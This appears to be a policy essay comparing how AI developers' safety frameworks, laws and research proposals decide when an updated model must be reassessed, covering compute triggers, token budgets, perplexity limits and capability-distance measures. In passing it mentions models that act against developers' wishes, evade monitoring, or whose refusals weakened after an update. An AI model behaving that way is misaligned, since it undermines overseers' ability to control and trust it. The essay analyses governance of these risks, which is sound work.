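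The terms of the testing framework are not public, and The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an update, a larger token budget or new tools would lead to another round of testing. Even if they could, access to a model before release would do little for case C, because the gain comes later.

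In September, companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. It is not yet clear whether those standards will require auditors to check how companies handle updates and other later gains.

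## When AI companies' own policies call for a new assessment

State laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so what happens after an update depends largely on what the companies wrote. The leading developers had such policies before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these documents later became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. All three companies began with numerical triggers for new tests but have since dropped most of them.

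### Fourfold, twofold and sixfold

Early policies called for a new assessment when "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, rose by a set factor. Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise, including during a training run. It also promised tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's policy, which set the threshold at a twofold rise during training runs. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

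The number of tests depends heavily on the chosen factor. If a company increased effective compute a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests along the way (2^6 = 64), Anthropic's three (4^3 = 64) and Google DeepMind's two (6^2 = 36).

Anthropic explained its factor of four in terms of a safety buffer. It wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute. A model that only just avoided the warning in one round could grow fourfold in effective compute by the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6/4). That margin allowed training to continue during the tests.

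Later gains could use up this buffer. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the dangerous level with known post-training techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training, so the buffer had to cover techniques that cost more or had not yet been invented. Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements improved a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would, and a new one of that size would use up most or all of a sixfold buffer. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took about 5% of V3's chip time, well above Anthropic's 1% limit.

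Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed about $1,000 of inference compute per attempt in tests of autonomy, roughly the cost of hiring a human expert for eight hours. This was a large budget even by later standards, since AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each in 2026. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

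Anthropic also planned to stop offering a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks if it discovered that earlier tests had underestimated the model. Its current policy has no comparable rule.

### Measuring effective compute

Effective compute treats better methods as if they were additional training compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. That increase would have required new tests under Anthropic's early rule but not under Google DeepMind's.

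A developer can't read the efficiency gain off its hardware. As with a compute-equivalent gain, it has to estimate how much compute the old method would need to match the new model, which means training models of several sizes. Anthropic suggested using prediction error on a set of test data. In the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so a fourfold rise multiplies the error by:

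4^(−0.15) ≈ 0.81

The error falls by about 19%, which a developer can easily detect during pre-training.

Reinforcement learning leaves the base model's prediction error unchanged, so by this measure V3 and R1 have the same effective compute. A developer could compare scores on tasks instead, but R1 improved far more on competition mathematics than on questions about obscure facts, so the result would depend on the tasks. By 2025 Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets from relevant fields, such as programming and science, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes how to measure effective compute as an open research question.

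With scaffolding, each combination of model and software would need its own figure. An agent would have no figure if no model could attempt its tasks without tools.

Inference compute raises a similar difficulty. Using ten times as many tokens may improve a model's performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. Whether that passes Anthropic's trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute, without any further training, depends on where in this range the true figure falls. A model sold with several token budgets would also have several values of effective compute.

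Anthropic therefore used calendar time for everything except pre-training, explaining that it did not yet have a more precise metric. A date is easy to check, but capabilities don't improve at a steady rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so even a rule requiring tests every three months might not have required any between the two releases.

### How Anthropic's trigger changed

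In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In its review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that the latest tests had finished three days late. Some had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It dropped the fixed buffer because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer should be.

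The case for a longer interval is reasonable, because a rushed test with weak elicitation can miss more than a few months' worth of progress. But the change also doubled how long gains could build up without a full assessment.

Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had to do a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had been fully assessed. This meant a fourfold rise in effective compute on tests in risky fields, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. The rule covered both existing and new models, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment earlier.

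Comparing each model with the last one assessed, rather than the last one released, prevents a company from avoiding the rule through a series of small updates. If each update is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.4, no single update comes close to the trigger, but five together are equivalent to multiplying it by 1.4^5, or about 5.4.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the fourfold trigger. One reason relevant to the trigger is that Anthropic no longer thought it could specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Its main argument for the rewrite was that if one company pauses development to add safeguards while others continue, those with the weakest protections set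 the pace, but this does not explain why the trigger was removed.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must publish an analysis of a newly released model if it considers the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The policy does not define "significantly". Effective compute now appears only in a footnote about the speed of AI progress, where a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

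The comparison with every analysed model leaves a gap. Anthropic does not have to publish an extra analysis if an update brings a cheap model up to the level of its best one, even if far more people use the cheap model. This matters little if the two have equally strong safeguards, but otherwise the update could increase the risk considerably.

A change can also take more than six months to appear in a Risk Report. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 1 January describes the models as of 2 December, a change on 3 December may not appear in a Risk Report until 1 July, almost seven months later. Anthropic introduced this lag in July so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice.

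Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. An outside organisation checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but it does not judge the results.

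Anthropic's policy also covers some unreleased models. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, either from automated research or from acting against its developers' wishes, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

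### OpenAI's test of a plausible chance

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. It has no trigger based on effective compute. The earlier version had one, set at a twofold increase, but OpenAI does not mention its removal in the list of twelve key changes.

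OpenAI said its testing had to change because advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models with less training than before, and because it was releasing models more often. It adopted automated tests that it could run for every covered release, supported by occasional "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. Its explanation is a good argument against relying on training compute to decide when to reassess a model, as R1 showed, but a weaker one for having no fixed interval between assessments, since a company that releases models more often has more changes to keep track of.

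The framework's examples of covered deployments include the public release of any frontier model, and incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" gains. They also include changes to how an existing model is offered, such as when OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it or adds a major feature, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

Under a footnote in OpenAI's policy, if the company fine-tunes or distils a model that it rated below High, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. OpenAI would have such a reason only if it tested the new version at least lightly or learned about the gain from users after release.

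The rule is also less useful for models that have already reached the top rating. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical. If an update made the model twice as good at hacking, the model would not cross another threshold. OpenAI would have to reassess it only if it counted as a new frontier model or if the existing safeguards no longer matched the risk.

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision on release and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

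OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving. It promises to watch for better techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". This could mean retesting released models or only improving the tests for future ones.

The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and models in development if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI applied it to an unreleased model, Astra, in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after recent tests, it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. The safety report on GPT-6 Astra followed 27 days later.

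### Google DeepMind's two conditions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is closest to the legal rules. The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. For later versions, it repeats the assessment if two conditions are met:

- The version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
- Google DeepMind believes that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

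Versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". The company calls a change that meets both conditions a "substantial modification", a phrase similar to the one California left undefined. The second condition resembles the European code's test for a new assessment.

After a post-training run, Google DeepMind checks whether the resulting version meets the conditions. It considers the version's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may add short automated tests for dangerous skills. It compares the version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so small gains can add up here as well.

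Checking a model after each post-training run suits reinforcement learning much better than waiting for a sixfold rise in effective compute. But the tests for dangerous skills are optional at this stage. If an update greatly improved a model's hacking but barely changed its general benchmark scores, Google DeepMind might decide that no further assessment was necessary.

In its full assessments, the company tries to use suitable scaffolding and inference compute, including for systems that others are likely to build with the model. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its dangerous capability levels, to warn of models that might reach those levels before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds, but it no longer commits to an interval between tests.

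The framework leaves decisions about acceptable risk to the "appropriate governance function", which it does not name. It covers internal use mainly where that use could be especially dangerous, for example when a model automates AI research or builds security systems. For misuse, the company requires safeguards against harmful requests only when it releases a model outside Google.

### What the critics objected to

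Critics have mostly objected to how much judgement the newer policies leave to the companies. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the 2026 version an improvement but finds its new governance section thin, too reliant on internal judgement and with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "clearer operational guidance" on how the company evaluates its models. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the new version better organised but "underspecified" and not much of a commitment, because it seldom states how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

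Numerical triggers have weaknesses too. Writing about OpenAI's first framework, thezvi warned that a company could satisfy the letter of its safety requirements while ignoring their purpose, but he worried more that it might fail to foresee a sudden jump in capability. A fourfold or twofold trigger is safe only if models improve fairly smoothly between tests.

Dropping the effective-compute triggers probably made little difference to outsiders. Companies rarely publish training compute, let alone their estimates of efficiency gains, so outsiders couldn't check whether a model had passed the fourfold threshold. The loss of fixed dates is more serious. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because it had set a date. It is the only one of the three companies that still promises a public assessment of its released models at a fixed interval.

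| Company | Numbers that remain | Wording that replaced the early trigger | Who decides | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months; 30 days for some internal models | "Significantly more capable" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Those with significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
| OpenAI | None for reassessment | "Plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | Safety Advisory Group on doubtful coverage; company leadership on release | Important internal agents and some models in development |
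| Google DeepMind | None for reassessment | "Substantial modification" | An unnamed governance function | Mainly high-risk internal uses |

### Releases with and without new reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The new Preparedness Framework, published the next day, gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term, so it would not have settled whether GPT-4.1 was one. Without a report, outsiders could not judge whether the model's capabilities justified the exemption, though OpenAI may still have run its internal tests.

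The dispute over Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think was similar. OpenAI's argument depended on what kind of model it had released and Google's on how much the model had improved, but each company had made the judgement itself. Google DeepMind has since published more detail about its method, but readers still can't apply the two conditions to an upgrade without seeing the test results and the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

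For GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI ran new tests in all three fields that its framework tracks and published a system card on the day of release. Two of its other safety reports that autumn were addenda, which are complete only when read with earlier reports.

The framework lets OpenAI carry over safeguards from one release to the next, and the company expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little additional testing of them. This is risky because steady capability scores do not show that a model's refusals still work after an update. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's biological capability had not jumped, but OpenAI still had to correct an early variant that rarely refused dangerous requests.

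Anthropic has also used a named model as a reference point. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. Anyone can compare a new model with Opus 4.5 on public benchmarks, so this promise was easier to check than one based on effective compute.

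### Cases A and B under the three policies

| Company | A: developer offers ten times the token budget | B: developer adds a 5% reinforcement learning update |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No immediate analysis; the next Risk Report must cover the model | Public analysis if the new version is significantly more capable than every model already analysed |
| OpenAI | Yes, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply and a new threshold may be within reach | Yes, if the update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
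| Google DeepMind | No clear trigger | A check after training; a full assessment if both conditions are met |

OpenAI's policy deals best with case A because it explicitly covers changes in how a model is offered. OpenAI also aims to test models at their most capable settings, so the earlier report may still apply if OpenAI has already tested the larger budget, but probably not if customers can now go well beyond what was tested.

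In case A, the model gets a larger token budget but no further training. Anthropic's policy requires an extra analysis when the company releases a more capable model, and it isn't obvious that a larger token budget makes the model count as one. Google DeepMind does its check after a post-training run, which case A doesn't include. It may also have covered the larger budget already, because it uses suitable inference compute in the first assessment. Both companies have signed the European code, which lists more inference compute among the possible reasons for a new assessment, so in Europe they may have to reassess the model even if their own policies don't require it.

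Case B shows that the companies had good reason to abandon compute multiples. The update raises training compute by only 5%, so the early compute triggers would have missed it unless the developer had measured the gain on relevant tasks. Anthropic's original three-month rule would have caught it, but perhaps only after customers had used the new version for weeks.

All three current policies can require an assessment of a 5% update. Google DeepMind's has the clearest procedure because the company checks new versions after training. Whether a full assessment follows depends on how each company interprets "significantly", "plausible" or "materially". Under any of the three policies, a company that looked mainly at general benchmarks could miss an update that made the model much better at hacking but nothing else.

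## Proposals to count more kinds of computing power

With a standard like "significantly more capable", the company that wants to release the model decides whether the model meets it. Outsiders can check a numerical limit more easily, and several researchers would keep one but change which computing power counts toward it. Some would add the computing power used in later training, and others would add what people use when they run the model. OpenAI has suggested basing limits on how well a model predicts text.

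### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests a rule that would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, as well as models above a smaller amount, such as 10^24, if their developers have post-trained them to use large inference budgets. Developers would still count the compute themselves and would have the same duties for covered models as they do now. R1, whose base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both the European and the American thresholds but would come under this rule.

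A recent disclosure from Anthropic strengthens the case for a lower threshold. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. If so, a rule that starts at 10^26 may miss some of the models lawmakers had in mind. Ord's lower threshold would probably cover them, since current Claude models can reason at length.

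The lower threshold would also cover much smaller companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000. Because most developers now train their models to reason, the second part of the rule could in practice replace the first.

The boundary would be less sharp than today's. For example, DeepSeek sold V3 as an ordinary chat model but used outputs from the R1 series in its post-training, so a regulator would have to decide whether that training prepared V3 for large inference budgets. Like other filters, the rule also does not address outdated assessments.

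### When later training counts

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards the existing threshold only once it passes 15% of the compute used to train the model. They want to leave out small adjustments, including safety training, because a regulator could not track tens of thousands of modified models. They would add together the compute from several updates, while the European guidelines leave open whether to do so. A developer that passed 15% would have to report it, perhaps within two weeks, as the European Union requires for its own threshold.

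The 15% rule creates a sharp jump in the count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds an update of 1.3 × 10^25. The update is 14.4% of the original, so it doesn't count, and the total stays at 9 × 10^25. California's law counts both, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, which is above its threshold. If the update is 1.4 × 10^25, or 15.6%, the whole update counts under both rules.

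*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the treaty would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is aimed at models that already exist. Without it, someone could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty and legally add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

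The two proposals disagree about R1. Its additional training took about 5.3% as much chip time as V3's training. If the chips did as many operations per hour in both, the additional compute was:

0.053 × (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Pistillo and Villalobos would not count this training, because it is well below 15%. The treaty would prohibit it if DeepSeek did it as a single run. The gap is much wider for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, where the 15% rule excludes updates of up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 300 times the treaty's limit.

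Each threshold fits its purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the amount of extra training that reliably improves a model in general, while Scher and colleagues want to stop progress. A fixed limit is also stricter for larger models, which suits a treaty meant to hold back the most capable ones. But as a trigger for reassessment, 10^23 FLOP would be so low that leading developers might pass it with nearly every update, and a 15% threshold would have missed R1.

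Under the treaty, governments would locate AI chips, track new ones and inspect how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 chips of the power of Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in training. Sixteen of them would then reach the post-training limit in:

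10^23 / (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about six months

A patient group could therefore pass the limit without owning enough chips to face routine inspection, although fitting a very large model onto so few chips would be difficult.

Inspectors would first determine whether chips are running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training new ones. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because much of it consists of the model writing attempts, which looks like ordinary use. The treaty would also let people give existing models more tokens. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research too, since better methods could make models more capable at any level of compute. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

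### Adding up training and use

If a measure based on training compute leaves out gains that come from use, it could be extended to count inference compute too. This is difficult because inference compute is tiny for a single task but enormous across all users.

For its attack on a weakened AES cipher, Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need:

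(10^9) × (2 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

The most intensive use of a model would add only 0.02% to the compute of a 10^24 FLOP training run. But if 50 million people each have the same model write 1,000 tokens a day for 100 days, they use another 10^24 FLOP and double the total. Simply adding inference compute to training compute would therefore mostly measure how popular a model is.

Counting how much each customer spends would be more useful. Ansari describes earlier proposals to have cloud companies keep records, help regulators verify and enforce the rules, and check the identity of customers who rent chips for advanced AI development. Cloud companies also run models for customers, so a regulator could require them to report unusually large spending on inference. The regulator could then ask what the customer was doing, or ask the developer to test the model at that budget. Ansari notes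 that nobody has yet worked out how this would work in practice. A training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of vast numbers of small requests, many of which come from other programs.

The reporting threshold would be hard to set. A threshold of $10,000 would cover a project like the $100,000 attack on HAWK, but also many ordinary businesses that use AI for customer service. A customer could avoid it by dividing the work between 20 accounts. Splitting the work may not make it much less effective, since several short runs can do better than one long one. Any plausible threshold would miss cheap attacks, because AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

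Another obstacle, Ord points out, is that inference can take place in many smaller data centres, while large training runs benefit from having their chips in one place. More companies can therefore supply inference, which makes identity checks and data-centre monitoring less effective. People who download a model and run it on their own chips would not appear in a cloud company's records.

Companies could also report how they divide their computing power internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this along with two other measurements, and the company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor all three. Such figures could reveal a shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning that a threshold for single models would miss. But the proposal sets no limit, so no figure would trigger a new assessment.

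### Weighing the logarithms

A combined formula can avoid the problem of simple addition by using logarithms, which turn a tenfold increase into a step of 1 whatever the starting point:

E = log₁₀ T + w × log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here T is training compute, I is the inference compute that a user can spend on one task, I₀ is a standard inference budget, and w is the weight given to inference. E is the model's equivalent training compute expressed as a power of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes E = 26. The developer would calculate E for the largest inference budget it offers and treat the model as covered if E exceeded 26.

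*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives some support to this form. It models reasoning as a search through a network of learned skills, and reproduces the earlier experimental finding that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The main difficulty is setting the weight, which is the inverse of the exchange rate between inference and training compute, because estimates of that rate vary. The table applies these estimates to a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as V3 was, when users can spend 100 times the standard budget.

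| Source of the weight | w | Equivalent training compute | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 0.71 | 8.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Ord's example | 0.75 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 0.86 | 1.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

Changing the weight from 0.71 to 0.75 determines whether the law covers the model, and present evidence is far too rough to distinguish between those values. A single weight also can't be right for every task. In the theory of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the best way to use inference compute depends on how hard the task is and how capable the model is. The formula's result also rises without limit, whereas scores on many benchmarks level off. HealthBench scores barely moved when the budget grew more than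 600-fold, but with a weight of 0.75 that increase would count as equivalent to over 100 times the training compute. The formula could still help a regulator decide which models to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for fines.

### Declaring the token budget

A regulator can take account of inference compute without converting it into training compute. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes three additions to the European code of practice:

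- Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model. Auditors could check this against signed technical specifications and usage logs.
- Developers would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, using benchmarks designed for several budgets.
- In high-risk applications, companies would log the model's full reasoning and let auditors see it on request. They would also disclose training methods that make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to how the model reaches its answers.

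The first two reforms would work well in case A, where the developer offers ten times the token budget. The declared maximum would rise above what the old tests covered, so the developer would have to test again at the new maximum. It would not need to estimate how much training compute the extra tokens are equivalent to.

However, a limit on a single call is a weak guide to what an agent can do. Huang and Yang's scaffolding worked around Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit on each request by sending it many requests, one after another. Caparelli Piochi recognises that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, so testers would also need to set a limit for the whole task.

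The paper also warns that inference compute can add up to far more than a model's training compute. That can be true of all the model's uses combined, but an ordinary task takes far less. For example, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a model that uses 100 billion weights take about 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into R1.

The developer of a downloadable model doesn't control its inference budget and could only state in its documentation how much inference the model can use. The reforms don't cover distillation, for which Caparelli Piochi suggests a separate duty to disclose which models a new one learned from. Logs are useful only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

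### Twenty ways to govern inference, and what they reveal about users

In September 2026 Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. The review rates each on a four-point scale:

1. A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
2. The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work.
3. Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
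4. The idea exists only in academic papers.

Ansari based the ratings on evidence from four companies and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and was one point more cautious on the other two. The agreement statistic was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it falls to 0.53 if a one-point difference counts as a full disagreement. Ansari does not put much weight on the statistic because the sample was small.

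Fifteen of the twenty methods got the best rating, which means only that the technology is available. A company's usage meter, for example, may work well for billing but not be secure enough to serve as evidence for a regulator. The methods also depend on the cooperation of the company running the model and on its users having limited skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Methods that rely on the cloud are much less effective when people run models on their own computers.

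Counting the computing power used to run a model means observing its users. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law has developed more slowly than the technology. Caputo wants governments to monitor inputs such as inference compute while protecting people's rights.

How much privacy users lose depends on what companies record and pass on. Providers already measure use in order to charge for it, so reporting a customer's total would require little new collection, although it would give the government new information. But a large total could come from an attack on a cipher or from translating a million invoices. To tell the two apart, somebody may have to read the requests or the model's reasoning, which can contain medical records, legal advice or trade secrets. The loss of privacy from reporting totals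 above a high threshold seems justified, because the reports would show where very large amounts of computing power are in use. Reading customers' work should require more evidence of danger than a large total.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of the compute that went into it. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity, which shows how badly a base model predicts unseen text, as a common measure for safety standards. As Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a certain milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and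 Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

A METR employee quoted by thezvi argued that perplexity has an important advantage over training compute because it also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, though he was unsure that it was exactly the right measure. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude supports this argument, because it suggests that leading models may need less compute than outsiders assume.

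However, a common limit would require testing every company's models in the same way. OpenAI measures its models on its own source code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights. An outside body could test every company's base models on a secret set of texts, provided none of those texts were in the training data.

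Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out. The first is that perplexity does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A tightening limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

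Kaplan also argues that developers could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that a model's perplexity got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

The last objection is that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic also warns that companies could use a period of limited pre-training to find better ways to train (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

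The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are hard to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in which limits the industry adopts. The objection about incentives applies most strongly to a limit on perplexity alone, and Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements. MIRI's treaty addresses the same incentive by limiting post-training separately.

A perplexity limit could help companies decide when to train a more powerful base model, but not when to reassess an existing one, because none of the changes in the four test cases would alter the base model's perplexity. Kaplan would also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

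## Proposals to reassess by capability, by date or by agreed plan

Regulators want to know what a model can do now, which training compute, token budgets and perplexity measure only indirectly. Testing the model again measures this directly, but a full assessment takes weeks, so somebody has to decide when one is worth doing. That decision could be based on quick tests, a fixed schedule, or a plan that the developer and regulator agree beforehand. Other proposals would regulate the company as a whole, or make the first assessment demanding enough to cover later gains.

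### Measuring how far a model has changed

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside researchers when a modified model should count as a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing how the old and new versions behave. As in the European code, the amount of compute used for an update would not matter.

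One of their methods gives each version a level in four cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks are that it can solve. The distance between two versions is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction. Suppose an update raises a model's level by 0.3 in one domain and 0.2 in another, and leaves the other two alone:

0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.5

If a later update raises the first domain by another 0.4, the distance from the original grows to 0.9. Small updates in the same direction add up, which is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to a measure that records only the largest single change.

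Their other method, CAPA, compares the two versions' answers question by question:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If both versions get 80% of four-option questions right, chance alone would make them both right on 64% and give them the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, or 65.3% in total. Suppose they actually agree on 90%:

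(0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

CAPA would be 1 if the answers were identical. It shows that the update changed some of the model's answers, even though the overall score stayed the same. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that the model gives to each option.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability levels because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth. They accept that a model which improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. That may suit a legal definition, but a trigger for safety tests that worked this way could miss a gain confined to hacking, as general benchmarks can. A safety trigger should depend on the largest rise in any dangerous skill and, separately, on whether the model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

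*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) leaves policymakers to choose the threshold for a new assessment, which will not be easy. The paper includes a sample audit of a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of test cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The audit does not settle whether the model needs a new assessment, because the AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" contains no number.

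In a quick test, chance variation can also look like a real change. If a model's true success rate is 50% and a tester runs 100 tasks before an update and 100 after it, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. With 400 tasks each time, that falls to about 7 points. A trigger set at 10 points would therefore cause many false alarms with the 100-task test. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the provider of an agent cannot tell ordinary variation from a real shift in behaviour unless it can replay the agent's choice of tools and changes to its memory.

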